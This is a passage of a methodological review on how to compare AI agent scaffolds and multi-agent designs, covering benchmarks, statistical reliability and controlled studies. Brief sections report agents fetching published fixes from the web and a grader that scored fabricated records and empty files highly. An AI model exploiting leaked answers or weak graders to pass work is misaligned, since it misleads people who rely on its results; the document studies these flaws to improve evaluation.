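It fits the averages in the table less well. On Workbench the single agent scored 62.9%, yet the decentralised team gained 3.5 points. On Terminal-Bench the single agent scored 34.4%, yet the centralised team lost 6.6 points.

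The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. The fitted model represents the threshold as an interaction between single-agent accuracy and the number of agents, and this term is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The clearest remaining effect is that all designs score higher where the single agent scores higher, which doesn't show that teams stop helping.

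Noise can create a similar pattern. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so a lucky single-agent run raises the measured baseline and lowers the gain. Each configuration had only 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which gives a 50% score a standard error of 11 points. Using one single-agent run to measure the baseline and another to calculate the gain would remove this bias.

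Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, presented an earlier version of the study, covering 180 configurations, as the first "quantitative scaling principles" for agents. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* by Kim, Gu and colleagues, adds the two coding benchmarks and more cautiously calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Their model picks the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but those configurations come from benchmarks also used to fit the model. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that such principles come from tasks without a user. It argues that where agents do serve users, a multi-agent design should have to be shown to have an advantage over a single agent.

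### Long contexts against lossy handoffs

Anchan and Sen explain the conflicting results as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, which they call the *attention tax*. A fresh agent has a short context but starts from a summary that may omit something, which they call the *handoff tax*. Dividing the work helps when it reduces the attention tax by more than the handoff tax it adds.

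To add errors over many steps, they measure the loss at each step as −log(1 − error rate). Suppose this loss rises by *λ* for every token in context. Each step adds *k* tokens, a summary has *s* tokens, every handoff adds a loss of *h*, and a new agent takes over after each step. At step *t*, the single agent's context is then *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* tokens longer than the fresh agent's. Summing the extra loss over a task of *L* steps and comparing it with the cost of the handoffs shows that dividing the work wins when

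*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*).

In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent reconciles a ledger and each transaction adds 400 tokens. With a 300-token summary, *h* = 0.02 and *λ* = 0.000005, the right-hand side is 21.5, so dividing the work is better from 22 transactions onwards. Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, and on long ledgers the best number of transactions per agent is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)), or 4.5 here. If a longer context does no harm, *λ* is zero and the single agent does better at any length, which agrees with Tran and Kiela's argument.

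Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open LLM, on 100 ledgers of each length. Either one agent handled the whole ledger, or a new agent took over after every five transactions.

| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% in the shortest contexts to 71% in the longest. The model used measurements of the two taxes to predict that dividing the work would do better from 10 transactions onwards, and its predicted success rates were within 9 percentage points of the results. The shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so the experiment did not test the crossover. At 100 transactions, both systems generated about 10,000 tokens and the single agent read ten times as much input, so extra compute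 doesn't explain the advantage of dividing the work.

Handoffs were easier in this task than in most real ones, where you can rarely know in advance what a summary must include. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number, and the earlier one was usually 3 to 12 steps back. The handoff note had to list the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, so a correct note contained almost everything the next agent could need.

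The benefit doesn't require a second agent either. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that clears its context and continues from a summary counts as a divided system. Many ordinary ReAct loops do this when they summarise their history. A fair test of delegation on long tasks should therefore compare it with a single agent that manages its context well, which the ledger experiment did not include.

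The trade-off helps explain much of the evidence. Tran and Kiela's questions are short, so splitting the context among a team does little to improve attention, and the handoffs still add overhead. PlanCraft's tasks are also short, and each step depends on the one before. Finance questions, by contrast, involve long documents that agents can read separately.

This explanation is also hard to confirm on another long-document task. Jwalapuram and colleagues asked models to calculate results for several investors from transactions buried in long price tables. An expert-designed team raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 with self-consistency to 96.5 and cost 16% more. The same design raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26.1 to 36.1, but GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen attribute GPT-5's gain to giving each investor a fresh context, and suggest that GPT-4o made too many mistakes even in short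 contexts to benefit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists the GPT-5 result as a case where the team and the single agent had different tools. Giving the single agent the same tools would help show whether the gain came from the fresh contexts or the tools.

### When equal budgets are the wrong test

Some designs are useful because they use more compute. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one. By the figures given earlier, multi-agent systems use almost four times as many tokens as single agents. Tran and Kiela read Anthropic's article as arguing that much of the multi-agent advantage comes from this extra compute. Comparing at an equal budget hides a real benefit if a team can turn more tokens into better answers and a single agent can't.

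Tran and Kiela's results include a hint of this. As the cap increased from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent's average rose by only half a point, while the ensemble's rose by almost 5 points, enough to catch up with the single agent but not to overtake it.

Another reason to delegate is speed. Suppose a question needs five searches of two minutes each. An agent that runs them one after another takes ten minutes, while a team that runs them in parallel and spends a minute on planning and combining takes three. The user may accept the extra tokens to save seven minutes. But many current models can request several tool calls at once, so the single-agent baseline should be allowed to search in parallel too. Debate gains less from parallel work because each round has to wait for the previous one.

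Running every system at several budgets and plotting accuracy against the resources it actually used addresses both problems. Total tokens, dollars and elapsed time can each have a separate plot. Tran and Kiela's results for Qwen3-30B on FRAMES show how a single budget can mislead in either direction. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the thinking tokens used in brackets.

| Cap | Single agent | Parallel roles | Ensemble |
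|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.1 (100) | 20.7 (100) | 14.6 (100) |
| 1,000 | 25.2 (800) | 24.0 (999) | 21.0 (1,000) |
| 10,000 | 26.3 (1,307) | 27.1 (4,850) | 26.3 (5,571) |

At a cap of 10,000 tokens, the single agent matches the ensemble with less than a quarter of the thinking tokens the ensemble uses. The parallel-roles team uses almost four times as many tokens as the single agent and scores 0.8 points higher, a difference well within noise. The single agent's curve stops at 1,307 tokens because the model finishes thinking. Extending it to 4,850 tokens would require a majority vote over three or four single-agent samples, which Tran and Kiela did not test.

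Sajjadi Mohammadabadi builds the baseline curve by measuring the accuracy of votes over 1 to 16 samples and fitting a line that never falls as the budget grows. Picking the best of many baseline settings or team designs on the test questions would overstate the accuracy of the one picked. In a simulation with 20 team designs and no true advantage, choosing the design on the test questions produced an apparent gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% when choosing it on separate data.

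## How the choice of tasks decides the result

The centralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested scored 28 points higher than a single agent on financial questions and 29 points lower on crafting in Minecraft. On a suite with equal numbers of both tasks, the two designs would have scored about the same. With twice as many finance questions as crafting tasks, the teams would have won by 9 points.

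In any comparison, the overall difference between two scaffolds is the sum of *w* × *d* over all kinds of task, where *w* is each kind's share of the tasks and *d* is the difference in points between the scaffolds on that kind. Whoever assembles the suite sets the shares, often without thinking about it, and so partly decides which scaffold wins.

### Which tasks suit which design

Delegation can help most when a task splits into parts that agents can work on separately, as the finance questions did. A planner-executor suits work whose steps the model can foresee. A ReAct loop has an advantage when the work is unpredictable, because the model chooses each action after reading the result of the last one.

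One of the 100 everyday assistant tasks in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a task with a surprise. The agent has to pick a restaurant for four people, using 180 files of emails, chats and saved web pages. One saved page lists a bistro as open, but an email confirms a private booking there that evening. A plan written before the agent opens any file might include the step "check the opening hours". An executor could complete that step using the saved page and recommend the bistro, even though it is closed to other guests. The executor might also notice the email, but looking for it isn't part of the plan. A plan helps more when the request lists many requirements, because the executor then has a checklist.

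Task length also affects the result. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a scaffold change that shortens old tool results as the context fills up. The change roughly doubled scores when the context window was tight, but when the model had plenty of room, scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were close with and without it. Testing only short tasks would therefore have shown little benefit.

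### Floors and ceilings

Tasks that every scaffold solves, or that none solves, can't show a difference between scaffolds. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, of which 60 are always solved, 20 never are, and 20 could go either way. A scaffold that raises the pass rate on those last 20 from 40% to 60% gains only 4 percentage points overall, which a study of this size could easily miss.

Floors and ceilings can also make a scaffold look as if it suits some models better than others. If a scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by 1.5, a model that passed 50% of tasks will pass 60%, one that passed 90% will pass 93.1%, and one that passed 5% will pass 7.3%. The gains are 10, 3.1 and 2.3 percentage points, although the scaffold multiplied each model's odds by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues therefore analyse the logarithm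 of the odds instead of the pass rate. A buyer still cares about percentage points, but a claim that a scaffold suits one model better should hold on both scales.

A researcher can run a pilot and keep only the tasks on which results vary, but this selection can bias the comparison. If the pilot uses only the ReAct loop and the researcher keeps the tasks it failed, the suite will be full of tasks on which that loop is unusually weak. A planner-executor that is no better overall will then beat it, even if the researcher reruns both scaffolds on the selected tasks.

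Arjmandi's screening run may have had a mild form of this problem. It used only the two vendors' own systems, and all 24 tasks on which they disagreed went into the final 80, so these tasks went from 9% of the full suite to 30% of the final set. Judging by the published pass rates, Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's scaffold solved 7 of the 24, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's solved the other 17. If the scaffolds caused some of those failures, the selection worked against Anthropic's scaffold and in favour of OpenAI's in the later comparison with deepagents. The study's overall differences are in those directions, but both are small and well within noise.

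### An average of two opposite effects

The near-zero difference for Opus looks quite different once the tasks are split by type.

| Tasks | Number | Anthropic's scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 61 | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Contest | 19 | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| All | 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |

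Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9.0 points on tasks from the company's own code and led by 23.7 points on programming contest problems. These two groups made up 61 and 19 of the 80 tasks, which gives an overall difference of −1.25 points. The full suite had a larger share of contest problems, 77 out of 256. If the same two differences were weighted by the full suite's shares, Anthropic's scaffold would lead by 0.8 points.

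Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, which considerably weakens the evidence. The study plan included a prediction that any advantage would depend on the type of task, but it didn't specify which types to compare. To test the split, Arjmandi shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels among the tasks many times. The shuffled labels rarely produced a gap as large as the real one of 32.7 points (p = 0.003). But that p-value is valid only if no other split was considered, and Arjmandi can't reconstruct how many others were candidates. Correcting for four planned tests raises it to 0.013, and an earlier correction for seven tests gave 0.10.

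GPT-5.5 solved all 19 contest problems in both scaffolds, so its results can't show whether the split is real. The split is best treated as a hypothesis for a new study with more contest problems. The interval for those problems extends about 21 points either side of the estimate, and narrowing it to 10 points either side would take roughly 19 × (21/10)², or 84 problems.

### Leaked answers

A leaked answer has much the same effect as a task that is too easy. When Liu and Han allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of trials. If the fix leaks at that rate under both scaffolds and every leaked trial passes, only the other 29% of trials test how well the agent repairs code. A true gap of 10 points would then shrink to about 3.

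Models may also have seen the answers in training, which is harder to detect because nothing appears in the log. Arjmandi's repository tasks were private, and the contest problems all appeared after 2 March 2026, at least 30 days after the latest training cutoff among the models tested. Before each scored phase, the software also checked which model the provider was serving. One variant of Gemini had a cutoff in March 2026, so if the provider had silently substituted it, the 30-day gap would no longer have been guaranteed. However, outsiders can't inspect private tasks or repeat experiments that use them.

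A scaffold can be contaminated even when the model isn't, because long tuning on a benchmark can build some of the answers into the scaffold's prompts and tools. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scaffolds written for one benchmark may be overfitted to it in this way.

### Graders and format rules

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested the original grader of their trade-records benchmark by submitting records they had made up. The invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct ones. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648. The grader compared the number of rows with the number the agent reported and gave credit for logging a retry, but never checked the records against the true ones. Correct records with a contradictory report lost 0.398. Under a grader like this, a scaffold that writes neat reports can beat one that finds the right data.

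Some faults in tasks are easy to check for. For every task, Arjmandi checked that the reference solution passed, that the unchanged code failed, and that repeated grading gave the same verdict. These checks caught one defective reference solution. They don't catch a grader that rejects valid alternatives, and about 30 of the repository tasks may have that fault, because their tests require exact internal names that a correct solution need not use. Submitting a few deliberately wrong answers and a few unusual correct ones would test whether a grader accepts wrong solutions or rejects valid ones.

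Scaffolds can score differently even when the grader is sound. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench grades outcomes, yet Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that switching between its four scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267 out of 1.

Rules about the form of an answer are harder to judge, because users often care about form. In ShellBench's restaurant task, the user asks for a short note that names the files the choice is based on. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

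Koc and colleagues then rescored most of the benchmark without the criteria for naming sources and handling outdated information. The table gives average pass rates, in percent, across the eleven models that ran in all five scaffolds.

| Scaffold | All criteria | Without those criteria |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 45.2 | 61.2 |
| Pi | 45.2 | 61.9 |
| Hermes | 45.1 | 61.8 |
| Codex | 45.0 | 62.7 |
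| Claude Code | 42.9 | 59.7 |

Codex moves from fourth place to first. The top four were initially within 0.2 points of each other, so their order meant little, but Claude Code comes last under both rules. The restaurant request asked for sources, so the stricter score is the right one for someone choosing a product. For a comparison of loops, adding a sentence to the shared prompt that tells every scaffold to name its files might remove the difference.

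ShellBench also shows the limits of grading with a language model. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the twelve models under test, judged 90 of the 100 tasks. Human annotators agreed with 186 of its 198 sampled passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so the judge seems too strict. A task passes only if every criterion does, so one wrong fail can make a good answer fail the whole task. In another check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

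### What to fix before running

A researcher should first write down which tasks the result is meant to cover. Koc and colleagues started from 10.5 million requests to personal assistants that users had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests, took the 250 largest groups, and kept the 233 that were coherent as starting points for task writers. Their results therefore cover common requests and leave out rare ones by design. "Software engineering" would be too vague a description, since it covers both Arjmandi's repository tasks and the contest problems.

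The plan should also name the *strata*, the groups of tasks on which the scaffolds might differ. These could be separable and sequential tasks, short and long tasks, or questions with and without a file to read, as in GAIA. For each stratum, the researcher should state which scaffold they expect to do better, the number of tasks, and the stratum's weight in the overall score.

It helps to use difficulty labels that someone else assigned. Liu and Han's hard set contains every SWE-bench Verified task in the two hardest bands of the existing annotations, so they could not pick tasks that suited a scaffold. Reporting results separately for each difficulty level also matters, because an average alone would have hidden that OpenCode's large lead over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash appeared only on the hard tasks.

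The rule for excluding tasks should not depend on which scaffolds passed them. Liu and Han left out eight tasks because grading them requires a public web service. Dropping a task because "the planner misunderstood it" would be unfair unless the researcher had planned to inspect every scaffold's failures in the same way. An unexpected pattern found after the runs can be reported as a hypothesis, as Arjmandi's split was.

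### Why more tasks may not help

A larger suite reduces the influence of any single task, but it can't make up for testing too few models or scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, mainly with 29,923 trials from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its data cover nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

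For each benchmark, the analysis expresses the log-odds that a model solves a task in a given scaffold as an overall average plus six effects. It estimates the variance of each effect, which measures how widely the effect's values are spread.

| Component | Variance | Large when |
|---|---|---|
| Model | σ²_M | Some models are better in every scaffold |
| Scaffold | σ²_A | Some scaffolds are better with every model |
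| Task | σ²_I | Some tasks are harder for everyone |
| Task and model | σ²_IM | Models are good at different tasks |
| Task and scaffold | σ²_IA | Scaffolds help on different tasks |
| Model and scaffold | σ²_MA | Scaffolds suit some models better than others |

What remains is chance variation in single trials, with a variance σ²_e of π²/3, or about 3.29. (This remainder also absorbs any effect specific to one task, model and scaffold together, because the leaderboard has few repeated runs.)

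To rank the models, a researcher wants σ²_M to be large compared with whatever could change their order. A hard task lowers every model's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The same goes for a poor scaffold, provided every model uses it. Only effects that favour some models over others count as noise. With *n_i* tasks and *n_a* scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/*n_i* + σ²_MA/*n_a* + σ²_e/(*n_i* *n_a*)).

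Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It is the square of the correlation between the measured scores and the scores the models would average over all similar tasks and scaffolds.

Now let the number of tasks grow without limit. The two terms divided by *n_i* vanish, and the reliability approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/*n_a*).

Testing more scaffolds, not more tasks, is the only way to reduce the effect of the interaction between model and scaffold. On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, the reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

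The same leaderboard ranks complete systems with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. If someone plans to use a particular model in a particular scaffold, the fit between the two is part of what they want to measure, so it no longer counts as noise.

Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks helps more than adding tasks to one. For a ranking meant to hold across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 from a single benchmark and 0.75 from the same number of tasks spread over all nine. They estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144 in total, compared with over $47,000 for the full leaderboard.

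The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and developers had often built one of them for that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also calculate how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models. For Online-Mind2Web, they get 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the models are nearly equal, it will be low even on an excellent benchmark.

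### Ranking scaffolds instead of models

Hardy and colleagues rank models and systems, but swapping the roles of models and scaffolds in their formula gives a version for ranking scaffolds. This is a derivation from their method and not one of their results. With *n_m* models, the reliability is

σ²_A / (σ²_A + σ²_IA/*n_i* + σ²_MA/*n_m* + σ²_e/(*n_i* *n_m*)),

and with unlimited tasks it rises to σ²_A / (σ²_A + σ²_MA/*n_m*).

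Suppose the scaffold variance is 0.2 and the interaction variance is 0.3. With one model, the reliability can't exceed 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.40, however many tasks the researcher runs. With five models, the limit is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3/5) = 0.77. The next table gives the reliability for finite numbers of tasks, using a task-and-scaffold variance of 1.0, which is close to Hardy and colleagues' estimate across all nine benchmarks.

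| Models | 20 tasks | 100 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Running five models on 20 tasks takes as many trials as running one model on 100, but it raises the reliability from 0.37 to 0.58. If the effects are normally distributed, a study with a reliability of 0.40 would put two randomly chosen scaffolds in the right order 72% of the time, and a study with a reliability of 0.77 would do so 84% of the time.

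These caps apply to claims that one scaffold is better in general. A team that will use only one model can test that model alone, and then more tasks do help. The team may need many tasks, because scaffolds seem to differ a lot in which tasks they help with. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that this variation is larger than the corresponding variation between models. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

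### Why large studies disagree

ShellBench is one of the largest designed comparisons so far. Koc and colleagues ran twelve models in five production scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each of the 100 tasks. One combination of model and scaffold was missing, leaving 53,100 trials. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds. Among the eleven models with complete data, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 0.4%, and their interaction, including noise, for 4.0%.

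The 95.7% depends on having both weak and strong models in the study. Among the five best models, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the scaffold's rises to 16.5%.

The small average differences between scaffolds also hide opposite effects, as Arjmandi's did, but across models instead of tasks. In Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8 points below its average over the five scaffolds, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 4 points above theirs. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

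Some of this may have little to do with how well the agents work. In Claude Code, Muse Wonder Full scored 9 points below its average and produced no files in 19% of its runs. If those runs had passed at its usual rate of 47%, it would have gained about 9 points and closed the gap. Missing files don't explain the result for GPT-6.1 Sol, which failed to produce files in only 1% of its Claude Code runs.

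ShellBench's figures also allow a rough check on whether any scaffold is better in general. With five scaffolds and eleven models, the scaffold accounts for 0.36% of the variance with 4 degrees of freedom, and the scaffold-model interaction accounts for 4.0% with 40. That is 0.09% and 0.10% per degree of freedom, so the scaffold averages differ no more than the interaction and noise alone would produce. Claude Code's deficit of about 2 points could easily shrink or disappear with another eleven models. OpenClaw's first place, by 0.01 points over Pi, means nothing. This matters because Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw and several co-authors maintain the scaffold.

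Results on scientific tasks were similar, but for a different reason. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* introduced Corral, a testing framework with environments for molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The choice between ReAct and structured tool calling had a minor effect on success in these environments. How closely the available tools matched the task mattered more. The researchers measured this match by comparing the meanings of the tool and task descriptions.

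A later Corral study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), compares two scaffolds that differ only in how the model requests tools. ReAct puts the requests in the model's text, while structured tool calling uses the provider's native format. The comparison is clean because everything else in the benchmark is the same, but it tests only a small difference. A finding of little effect is not evidence about planning or delegation, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current.

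Gundlach and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their initial regression predicted the log-odds of success from the benchmark and log price, and explained 52% of the variance. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In some cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

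On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised scaffold that debugs its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. But on GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to one built for research helped some models and hurt others.

Several features of this analysis favour scaffolds over models. Better models tend to cost more, so accounting for price first removes some of what the model would have explained. Most scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit a scaffold's effect to that benchmark alone, while it has to use one effect per model for all the benchmarks that model ran on. Nearly every comparison is with the same general scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a baseline without tools would have made many of the other scaffolds look far better.

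The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. ShellBench compares five general-purpose products on one kind of work, without adjusting for price. In their leaderboard analysis, Gundlach and colleagues compare specialised scaffolds with a general one on several kinds of work, at a given price. ShellBench is more relevant to someone choosing between Codex and Pi for everyday errands, and the leaderboard analysis is more relevant to a company deciding whether to build a scaffold for one narrow task.

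### Incomplete grids

In a complete grid, every scaffold runs with the same models on the same tasks, so a strong model or an easy task helps them all equally. Public leaderboards are rarely complete. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds in Hardy and colleagues' data ran on a single benchmark. If one of these scores well, we can't tell from the data whether it is good in general or only on that benchmark. A statistical model can still give an estimate by using results from other combinations, but the uncertainty remains. Hardy and colleagues estimate how much scaffolds differ across benchmarks as a standard deviation of 0.79 in log-odds, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.74.

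Omitting one model from one scaffold's tests can change the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not run in Hermes, because restricting the model to DeepSeek's own servers would have required changes to the scaffold. Koc and colleagues therefore left that model out when they compared scaffolds, and Hermes came third. If they had averaged every available score, Hermes would have stayed at 45.1% and come first, because DeepSeek's below-average results would have pulled OpenClaw down to 44.8% and Pi to 44.9%.

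Leaving some pairings of scaffold and model untested can also hide interactions between the two. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Codex and Claude Code each ran with only one model, so we can't tell from those results whether Codex works especially well with its own model or would do as well with any other.

The combinations of model and scaffold missing from a leaderboard are probably not a random selection, because developers are more likely to submit a combination that works than one that doesn't. The published scores may therefore make the scaffolds look better than they are. A researcher who can't afford to run every combination should drop a whole model or scaffold, or run fewer tasks, instead of leaving out scattered combinations.

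## What controlled studies found about planning and ReAct across models

Unlike most leaderboards, Starace's GAIA study has a complete grid. Each of five models ran in a ReAct loop, a planner-actor-rater scaffold and a planner-executor, on the same 139 questions. Starace also registered four predictions before collecting any data:

1. On Level 1 questions, at least one model would score 10 points or more higher in its best scaffold than in its worst.
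2. The three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) would have smaller gaps than the mid-tier ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5).
3. Planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1.
4. The planner-executor would do best on questions that come with a file to read.

Each system attempted 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions three times, and GAIA's official scorer graded the answers. Of the 6,255 planned trials, 5,907 finished without a technical error, and the other 348 all used Claude models.

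The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, counting unfinished trials as failures. The figures in brackets leave out 314 trials that ended because of one technical error.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
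| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

### How the predictions fared

The first prediction held. At Level 1, Haiku scored 46% in both ReAct and planner-actor-rater but only 23% in the planner-executor. Gaps between the best and worst scaffolds are biased upward, but chance is very unlikely to produce a 23-point gap here. The study's largest gap is 28 points, for Opus at Level 2, but it falls to 14 if the unfinished trials count as failures.

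For the second prediction, Starace first tested whether scaffolds affect some models more than others. He compared two logistic regressions that predicted success from the scaffold, the model, the level and the question's difficulty. The second also let each scaffold's effect vary by model, and it fitted far better (χ² = 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). The test overstates the evidence because it assumes that a system's three attempts at a question are independent after adjusting for difficulty. But the p-value stays below 0.001 even if we divide the statistic by three, as though the repeats added no information.

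However, the direction differed from the prediction. Without the 314 trials, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrinks with ability in the Claude family at Level 1 (25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus) but not at Level 2 (26, 22 and 28). Starace offers two explanations and says the data can't show which is right. A good scaffold may matter more for a strong model when the task is hard, or Opus may have had little room to improve at Level 1, where it already scored 83% with ReAct.

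The third prediction held only for Claude. At Level 2, planner-actor-rater led ReAct by 14 points with Opus, 11 with Haiku and 10 with Sonnet, but by only 6 with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.5. Only the leads for Opus and Haiku are clearly above zero. Without the 314 trials, the three Claude leads are between 19 and 28 points, all clearly above zero. Starace concludes that the model's family, rather than its ability, determines whether this scaffold helps.

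The fourth prediction failed. Starace took the planner-executor's lead over ReAct on the 16 questions with a document attached and subtracted its lead on the other questions. Across five models and two levels, the difference was clearly positive once, clearly negative four times and unclear five times. The one positive result, for Opus at Level 1, disappeared without the 314 trials. This is only weak evidence against planning for file work, because Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered every Level 2 document question correctly with ReAct, so planning could not have improved their scores, and Haiku handled documents badly.

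### The unfinished trials

With Claude, the planner-executor and planner-actor-rater scaffolds searched the web through Anthropic's service. Midway through the study, this service began to return an error code that Anthropic's software library didn't recognise, which ended each affected trial. The error tended to occur after Inspect had trimmed the relevant web address from the agent's context. The ReAct loop used a different browser and never encountered this error. Another 34 trials ended because of content filters, overlong prompts or unreadable PDFs.

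Starace analysed the data in three ways: with all trials, counting errors as failures; without the 314 affected trials; and on the 132 questions for which every system finished at least one attempt. The third method gives much the same results as the first, because errors on those questions still count as failures.

Opus in the planner-actor-rater scaffold answered correctly in 180 of 258 Level 2 trials and lost 43 to the error. Its lead over ReAct is 14.0 points if all 43 would have failed and 30.6 if all would have succeeded. The headline figure of 28 holds only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. It is probably too high, because the error tended to end trials that were long enough to need trimming. The error was also more common on harder questions, ending 16% of Level 2 trials in the affected systems but only 8% of Level 1 trials.

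Comparing only first attempts would avoid most of this problem with the existing data. That leaves only a third of the trials, but almost none of them would be missing, because only 5 of the 314 errors occurred in first attempts. None of those 5 involved Opus.

### Tools, answer format and reasoning

The ReAct loop was Inspect's ready-made GAIA agent, which has a web browser, a shell and Python. The other two scaffolds had a search tool in place of the browser, plus a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges.

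This mismatch could explain the result for the Claude family. The search tool uses each provider's own service where one exists, so the planner-actor-rater scaffold may have helped Claude because Anthropic's search worked better for it than Inspect's browser did. The scores of the two larger Claude models fit this explanation. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, and without the 314 trials, both beat ReAct by similar amounts at Level 2 (28 and 27 points for Opus, 22 and 19 for Sonnet).

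The tools also make Starace's observations about behaviour harder to interpret. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per trial, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-executor. But reading a page in a browser can take several calls, while a search takes one. Starace also reports that, averaged over models, planner-actor-rater recovered from tool errors in 57% of cases and ReAct in 38%. Haiku's 100% recovery rate with planner-actor-rater comes from a single trial, and without Haiku both scaffolds average about 43%.

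GAIA's scorer requires a nearly exact match, so an agent that adds an explanation to a correct answer can fail. The planner-executor's prompts instruct the planner to restate the required format and the executor to return only the value. The planner-actor-rater's prompts include a similar instruction, and its rater can send back a badly formatted answer. Starace publishes these prompts but not the ReAct agent's default prompt, so readers can't tell from the paper whether all three scaffolds treated format equally. Using a more lenient scorer to regrade the answers marked wrong would show how much format mattered.

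Starace had planned to run every model with reasoning on, but switched it off because it made costs unpredictable in pilot tests. Starace did this by sending no reasoning setting, so any model that reasons by default may still have done so. If Gemini or GPT-5.5 reasons by default and Claude does not, some of the difference between families may come from reasoning.

### The comparison that isolates structure

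Only the comparison between planner-actor-rater and planner-executor holds the tools constant. The table shows the first scaffold's score minus the second's, in points, with 95% intervals. Errors count as failures.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +5.7 (−0.6 to +12.6) | +4.3 (−1.6 to +10.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 (−6.9 to +6.3) | +2.3 (−4.7 to +9.7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +23.3 (+13.8 to +32.7) | +20.2 (+11.6 to +28.7) |
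| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.3 (−10.7 to +7.5) | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 (−6.3 to +5.7) | −4.3 (−8.9 to +0.8) |

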